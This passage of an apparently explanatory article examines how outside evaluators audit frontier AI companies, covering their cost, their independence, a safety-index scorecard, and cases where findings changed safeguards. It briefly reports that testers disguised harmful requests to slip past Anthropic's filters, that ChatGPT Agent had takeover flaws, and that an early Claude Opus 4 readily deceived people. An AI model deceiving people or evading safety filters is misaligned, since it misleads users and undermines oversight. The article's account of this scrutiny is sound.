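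Enough scrutiny would require staff as well as money. METR's new funding commitments would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. But if each audit needed six people for four months, as Apollo's pilot does, a staff of 48 could complete only 24 a year, even if they gave up all other work. That might cover the handful of leading companies, but teams of six would not satisfy Chiodo, who thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of role on the development team.

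METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and a place to work. This removes the dependence on fees that distorted credit ratings. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access after a harsh report, which could hurt an organisation that exists to study frontier models as much as losing a client.

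Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the real test is whether an auditor suffers consequences for an unfavourable report. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have the government license independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, says that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on a few large companies and start "rubber-stamping".

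### Scorecards that need no permission

Some outsiders avoid these negotiations by grading companies on what is already public. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an edition of its AI Safety Index covering seven companies. A panel of independent experts graded them using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic did best, with a C+, and OpenAI got a C. No company scored above a D on preparing to control AI more capable than humans.

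No company sets the index's questions or approves its results, so the panel is free to say that a safety plan isn't good enough. Paid auditors in Illinois won't be required to make that judgment. But the panel relies on companies' own documents and can't inspect their internal practices, so a company with excellent private safeguards and poor documents would score badly. The institute has also called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, so a company could reasonably object that the index partly measures agreement with the institute's priorities.

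A bad grade also hurts an AI company less than a bad crash test hurt Rover, because someone choosing a chatbot to write emails has little personal reason to care whether its developer has a plan for controlling superhuman AI.

### When a finding changed something

Outside findings have most clearly changed safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them, and that it had restructured the filters instead of fixing only that flaw. The same month, OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that cooperation works. But they are somewhat more credible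 because they describe specific faults and repairs, and admitting a fault is mildly embarrassing.

Outside advice has also changed how a company tested a model. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked METR and other experts to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining the model. OpenAI, which had the final say, adopted 11 of the 22 recommendations it received, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added an evaluation of whether the model could help correct faulty laboratory procedures.

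The evidence that evaluators have affected releases is weaker. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic released a later version after further training, but its own staff had seen similar problems in the early one, so it might have made the same decision without Apollo. Publishing Apollo's advice let outsiders ask whether the later version was better.

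The effect of the Hugging Face investigation is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI had already said it would rewrite its safety framework when METR's report came out on 26 August. The investigators may have influenced the company privately before then, but the break-in itself was reason enough for the change. The report's clearer effect was to show people outside OpenAI how large the incident was, shortly before Amodei and Altman made their pledges.

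None of these cases shows an outsider getting a company to lower the level of danger at which it must act. METR came closest when it objected, in a review that few people outside the field would have read, that Anthropic was looking only for full automation of research. In November 2026, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. NPR reports that the findings alarmed many in the field and that some people called for new regulation of AI systems that help to build their successors. It took this separate investigation to turn METR's objection into a public argument about the law.
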